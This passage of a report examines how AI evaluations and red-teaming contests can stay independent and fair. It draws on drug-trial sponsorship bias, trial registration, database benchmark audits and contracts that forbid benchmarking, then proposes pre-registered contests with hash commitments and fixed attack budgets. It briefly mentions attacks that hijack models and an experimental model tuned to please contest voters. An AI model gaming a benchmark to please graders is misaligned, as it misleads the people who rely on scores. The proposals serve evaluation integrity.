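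Whoever runs the pool gains the influence that each company gives up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a shared standards body before Amodei's September proposals, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay in which Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Three large developers could write standards that suit their own methods and that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Pooling also doesn't solve the problem of access, since METR already has money from elsewhere and still needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building.

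Under accreditation, auditors would need a licence, which an outside body could withdraw if they slanted their findings. An auditor that lost its licence would lose every client, so the threat could outweigh the wish to please one of them. But accredited auditors need agreed standards to audit against, and AI has none for these reviews. Without them, an auditor might certify that a company had followed its own inadequate procedures. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, which sells evaluations, told Curi that many existing evaluations don't measure how often a model introduces software vulnerabilities or how much its responses vary.

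Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI document external evaluations in their reports on each model's risks and keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A regulator can check these reports and records later, but they don't make the evaluator independent.

Finally, a law could protect uninvited researchers by barring companies from suing them or closing their accounts over good-faith tests. Singh and colleagues' audit of Chatbot Arena shows how much such researchers can find, and they have no contract to lose. But they have only the public's access, so they couldn't have seen the evidence behind METR's reviews. It would also be hard to decide who qualifies for protection. A criminal probing for weaknesses could claim to be doing research, and so could a competitor, as the dispute over OpenAI's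 use of Claude showed. A workable law would probably have to require researchers to report their findings to the maker first, and it would have to override customer contracts that forbid benchmarking.

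## Rules from drug trials and database benchmarks, and their use with AI

Contracts that forbid benchmarking are older than the AI industry. Database companies introduced them after a dispute over test results in the 1980s, and later founded a body to check one another's claims. Drug companies have long paid for trials of their own products against rivals' products, and researchers have counted how often the sponsor's product wins. Both fields have tried remedies that organisers of AI contests could copy, though the evidence that these remedies work is weaker than the evidence that the problem exists.

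### Trials in which the sponsor's drug wins

Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. They hid the drugs' names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors judged that 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug. Peer review made no visible difference, as 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts favoured the sponsor's drug.

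These trials reached opposite verdicts on the same two drugs depending on who had paid, so the high rate can't be explained just by companies funding comparisons they had good reason to expect to win. All five trials that Eli Lilly funded against Janssen's risperidone found Lilly's olanzapine superior, according to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*. If two companies each fund ten trials of the same pair of drugs and 18 of the 20 favour the sponsor, at least eight must have favoured the worse drug, assuming one is better overall.

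Each trial may still have reported its own result accurately, because the sponsor chose the conditions. Heres and colleagues found several choices that could have helped the sponsor:

- **Dose.** Studies in the 1990s put the best dose of risperidone at 4–8 mg a day, with more side effects above that. Trials by its maker used 2–6 mg. Competitors consistently used more, and some trials allowed 12 mg. Trials involving olanzapine often stopped at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose.
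- **Comparator and patients.** Risperidone had been on sale for over five years when newer drugs were tested against it. Reports seldom stated whether the trial had excluded patients for whom risperidone had already failed. A sponsor could also test for weight gain against a drug already known to cause it.
- **Endpoint.** Some trials counted a drug as equivalent if it achieved just over 60% of the rival's effect. Others measured many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, or described only the favourable ones in detail.

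Heres and colleagues had no proof that these choices caused the results, and the two reviewers who looked for bias knew who had paid for each trial. The team thought most of the problems were subtle and not deliberate. Only repeating a trial without the suspect choice could show whether it had affected the result, which is roughly what DeepMind did in its second match against Stockfish. Heres and colleagues suggested that a sponsor ask the competitor to propose the dose for the competitor's drug, since the maker knows it best.

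The 90% figure doesn't show how much sponsorship matters, because independent trials often favour the newer drug too. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared company-funded studies with others. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 60% of independent studies were favourable, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that 76% of company-funded ones were. The evidence on harms came from only four papers and was too imprecise to show a difference.

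Sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding (concealing who receives which treatment). Cochrane concluded that the standard checks can't explain the bias. This is plausible, since a perfectly blinded trial can still use the wrong dose of the rival drug. Similarly, hiding names on Chatbot Arena didn't limit private entries.

### What happened when heart trials registered their outcomes

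Medicine's main remedy is trial registration, a form of pre-registration. Before publishing results, researchers enter the trial's design and primary outcome (the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked) in a public database. A 1997 US law created the best-known database, ClinicalTrials.gov.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

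Registration could have caused such a drop by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome by luck. If a team measures ten independent outcomes and reports the best, the chance rises to

$$1-0.975^{10}\approx 22\%.$$

The later trials give some direct support for this explanation. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to present those benefits as the main result, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 trials (48–56%), which is close to the old rate.

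Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design can't show that registration caused the drop. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. The sample is small, and ten of the 25 later trials came from four grants.

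The researchers could rule out some other explanations. Trials in both periods compared treatments with a placebo about equally often. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more common. Tougher outcomes in the later trials may explain part of the decline. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure or artery width, while most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. But among trials that counted such events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

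Disappointing results are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 mega-trials showed a significant benefit of the treatment on the primary outcome. Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years would be a better test of registration's effect.

Publishing a plan doesn't seem to remove the sponsor's advantage either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The rate was 90% when the full protocol was available and 84% when it wasn't, a difference that chance could explain. The most cited trials aren't typical, because successful trials tend to be cited more. Still, a sponsor can follow its published plan exactly and win because it chose a poor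 dose for the rival drug when it wrote the plan.

### How database companies came to audit one another

In the mid-1980s, computer and database companies advertised speeds measured on TP1, a benchmark that imitated cash-machine transactions. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, recounts that TP1 inflated results by leaving out the network and the pauses of real users, and that nobody supervised the tests. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others proposed a stricter test, DebitCredit. It required sellers to publish the full cost of the system and to complete 95% of transactions in under a second. Sellers often dropped the requirements that slowed their systems but still advertised the results as DebitCredit scores.

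IBM and its rival DEC were among those quarrelling over benchmarks. Tech Monitor reported that IBM was still waiting for DEC to publish a promised account of how it had arrived at its measurements.

In August 1988 the analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Its first benchmark, TPC-A, required a full disclosure report with all the test data. Rivals complained about one another's results as soon as they were published, and the council had no procedure for judging the complaints. It then assigned a technical board to investigate them, and the full council voted on whether to remove a result from the official list. In 1991 it added rules for advertising, which it sometimes enforced with fines.

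The hardest case came in 1993, when the Standish Group, a consultancy, accused Oracle of adding a database option purely to raise its TPC-A score. Oracle answered that it had followed the written rules, and Shanley grants that Oracle had some justification. The council never decided whether the accusation was true, but it banned "benchmark specials", features designed mainly to raise a score without helping real customers. Oracle withdrew its results rather than test the option against the new rule. Meta's experimental Maverick, which pleased Chatbot Arena's voters with emojis, might have broken a similar rule.

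That year the council also began requiring a certified auditor to approve every result before publication. Until then it could remove a bad result only after the seller had advertised it. A *TPC-C Full Disclosure Report*, for a later benchmark, names Tom Sawyer of Performance Metrics as the auditor of the configuration, the method and the price calculation, which puts his reputation at stake.

Shanley worked for the council, whose members sell the products it tests, so this account of its success calls for some caution. But Shanley also admits that the top TPC-A score rose 111-fold partly because companies learned how best to run the test, and not only because their products improved. An audit can confirm that a seller ran the benchmark properly, but it doesn't stop sellers from designing their products around it.

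### Contracts that forbid customers to publish benchmarks

In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a benchmark in which Oracle's database was very slow. DeWitt later told Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, that Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, had phoned the department's chair and said, "You have to fire this guy," but the university didn't. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) recounts that Oracle responded with a licence term that barred people from publishing benchmarks of its database. Other companies copied this "DeWitt clause", and Moran (2003), in *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause*, lists Microsoft and Sybase among them. IBM had no such clause when DeWitt spoke to Dyck.

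The clauses Moran describes ban only benchmarks that the seller hasn't approved. This protects sellers from a reasonable fear, that someone will run their product badly and publish the result, but it also lets them approve only flattering results. Suppose a product's true score is 60 and testers' results vary around it with a standard deviation of five points. If the seller approves only results above 60, the published average will be about 64, even though every tester was honest.

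Amazon uses its cloud terms to retaliate against restrictions on benchmarking. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) quotes a line in which the other party agrees that Amazon may publish benchmarks of that party's products, "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks" in that party's own terms. This doesn't help university researchers who have no product to bargain with.

Some AI companies now have similar clauses. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says in its *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026) that customers may not "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". Luma AI, which runs a service that generates media, uses nearly the same words in its *Terms of Service* (2026) and also forbids "any security or vulnerability test". It reserves the right to use data from its customers' activity for its own benchmarking. Two contracts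 don't show how common such terms are, and a company may never enforce them. But a researcher who tested for a flaw like the one Brave found in Comet would risk breaching terms like Luma AI's.

These clauses have already affected a published AI comparison. When Stenstrom and colleagues reran their business benchmark on a third server, they didn't name the company operating it because its terms prohibit benchmarking. They concede that outsiders can't reproduce that result even in principle.

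### What a pre-registered AI contest would fix

A pre-registered contest between AI systems would begin with a dated public plan. Most items in the plan address a problem that has already occurred in an AI contest or a drug trial.

| Item | What the plan would state | What readers could then detect |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Each entrant's exact model, host and system-level safeguards | A special version, or a change of host after a bad score |
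| Settings | Scaffold, tools, memory and reasoning level, with any objection from the developer | A rival run under poor conditions |
| Attack budget | Attempts, hours and computing power per scenario | More effort against one side |
| Judge | Who or what grades, by which instructions, and how many passes and failures people recheck | A grader replaced after an unwelcome result |
| Stopping rule | When testing ends, and who may end it early | A test stopped while the favourite was ahead |
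| Analysis | The main measure, the treatment of crashes and refusals, and the margin that counts as a tie | A headline picked from many results |
| Publication | A date by which all results appear, whoever wins | A loss that nobody published |

The stopping rule is easy to overlook. Suppose two systems are equally good, and the organiser checks for a significant difference after each fifth of the planned tasks and stops as soon as one appears. With the usual 5% threshold, those five checks give about a 14% chance of declaring a winner, compared with 5% for a single check at the end. The organiser can still check early and keep the overall chance at 5% if the plan sets a stricter threshold for each check.

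The promise to publish matters even if the organiser breaks it, because anyone can see from the public plan that the results are overdue. When a company tests its product privately and loses, outsiders never learn that the test took place.

Plans sometimes have to change, such as when a developer withdraws a model halfway through. A dated amendment lets readers see what the organiser already knew when making the change. Stenstrom and colleagues disclose, for instance, that they completed their full set of server checks on 13 August 2026, after two of the three runs on the same model. They therefore judged the servers used in those two runs in hindsight, and only the third server had to pass all the checks before its run.

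### Committing to a test without revealing it

A public plan creates a difficulty for held-out tests, because developers could train on any questions it contained. The organiser can solve this by publishing a hash of the questions, as Anthropic did for software flaws that it couldn't yet describe. The procedure has four steps:

1. The organiser puts the questions, answers and grading instructions into a file $T$ and generates a long random string $r$.
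2. It computes the fingerprint $h=\text{SHA-256}(r\,\Vert\,T)$, where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and $\Vert$ means that the string and the file are joined together.
3. It publishes $h$ before the contest, on a site that someone else runs and dates.
4. After the contest it releases $r$ and $T$, and anyone can recompute $h$.

There is no publicly known, practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint, so the organiser can't change an answer undetected. The random string stops people from guessing a short file's contents and checking the guess by hashing it. An organiser that wants to reuse the test can hash each question separately, with its own random string, and later reveal only a sample.

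The hash proves only that the test existed before the published results, so the organiser could still have run the contest in private first. It could draft 20 equally fair sets of questions, try them all, publish the hash of the set on which its own product does best, and then repeat the contest openly. By the arithmetic for picking the best of several Chatbot Arena entries, its product's score on that set in the private trial would be nearly 1.9 standard errors too high on average. The part of this luck that comes from the questions would remain in the open contest, because the questions stay the same.

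To prevent this, the organiser can commit to a pool of 1,000 questions and state in the plan that it will use the numbers from a future public lottery to select 200 of them. It then can't know in advance which questions will be selected. It could still fill the pool with questions that suit its own product, so each contestant should contribute an equal share.

Stenstrom and colleagues' software computes a hash of the run plan, which covers the tasks, the exact requests and the system's configuration, and allows additions to a run only if the hash is unchanged. This stops a tester from rerunning a few tasks under better conditions and splicing in the new scores. Unlike a public commitment, it doesn't show outsiders that the tester settled on the plan before seeing any results.

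### Rivals who agree on the test beforehand

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and agree in advance what each possible result would mean. Drug trial sponsors do a small part of this when they ask a competitor to set the dose of its own drug. Similarly, AI developers could each choose their own model's settings, within a common limit on cost. If the developers can't agree on a setup, the plan can require testing with both, as ARC Prize eventually did when it ran GPT-6 Astra with and without OpenAI's memory features.

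OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exercise was a collaboration between rivals, but each company chose and graded its own tests, and neither published a plan beforehand. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, but not publicly. Finke and Casper pre-registered their main analysis of whether models favour their makers, which shows that pre-registration can work for comparisons of AI models. However, their study involved no attacks, and the developers didn't help to design it.

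Computer chess leagues may come closest in practice, because they publish the conditions and run the games themselves. A full adversarial collaboration between leading AI developers, with a public plan and jointly chosen tests, would go considerably further. It is hard to say how common pre-registration is in AI, because developers have no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov where they must register their tests.

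Voluntary agreements also have a selection problem. A company that expects to lose has little reason to sign, so contests will tend to take place only when both sides think they can win. Medical researchers became less free to opt out when major journals made trial registration a condition of publication, but AI companies can announce results on their own websites, where no editor can require registration.

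### Whether a plan can cover adaptive attacks

The most serious objection to pre-registering a red-teaming contest is that nobody can script an adaptive attack. A plan that listed every message in advance would allow only fixed attacks, and when CAISI tried fixed attacks on GLM-5.2, none hijacked it.

The plan can fix the attack budget, the stopping rule and the definition of success without specifying the messages. It might allow each attacker 50 attempts or two hours per scenario, whichever runs out first, and end the scenario at the first confirmed success. Similarly, some drug trials let doctors adjust each patient's dose within a range set in advance. Heres and colleagues criticise fixed-dose trials as unrealistic, because doctors treating schizophrenia need that flexibility.

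Their examples also show how a range can be unfair. A minimum dose of 4 mg of risperidone stopped doctors from going lower when a patient had side effects. Similarly, a limit of five attempts would favour a system that usually fails only on the tenth. The series of preset budgets that *EvalSafetyGap* recommends would reveal that kind of choice.

A budget can't guarantee equal effort, because one attacker may work hard for two hours while another spends them repeating an old trick. The organiser can reduce the problem by hiding the systems' names, assigning attackers at random and paying the same for a success against any target. Testing the systems in random order would also keep the organiser from giving one side a late slot like o3's in Gray Swan's spring contest.

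Testers may also find a good attack too late to try it on the other systems. In their plan, the organisers can reserve the last day for replaying every successful attack against every system, and report those results separately from the main score.
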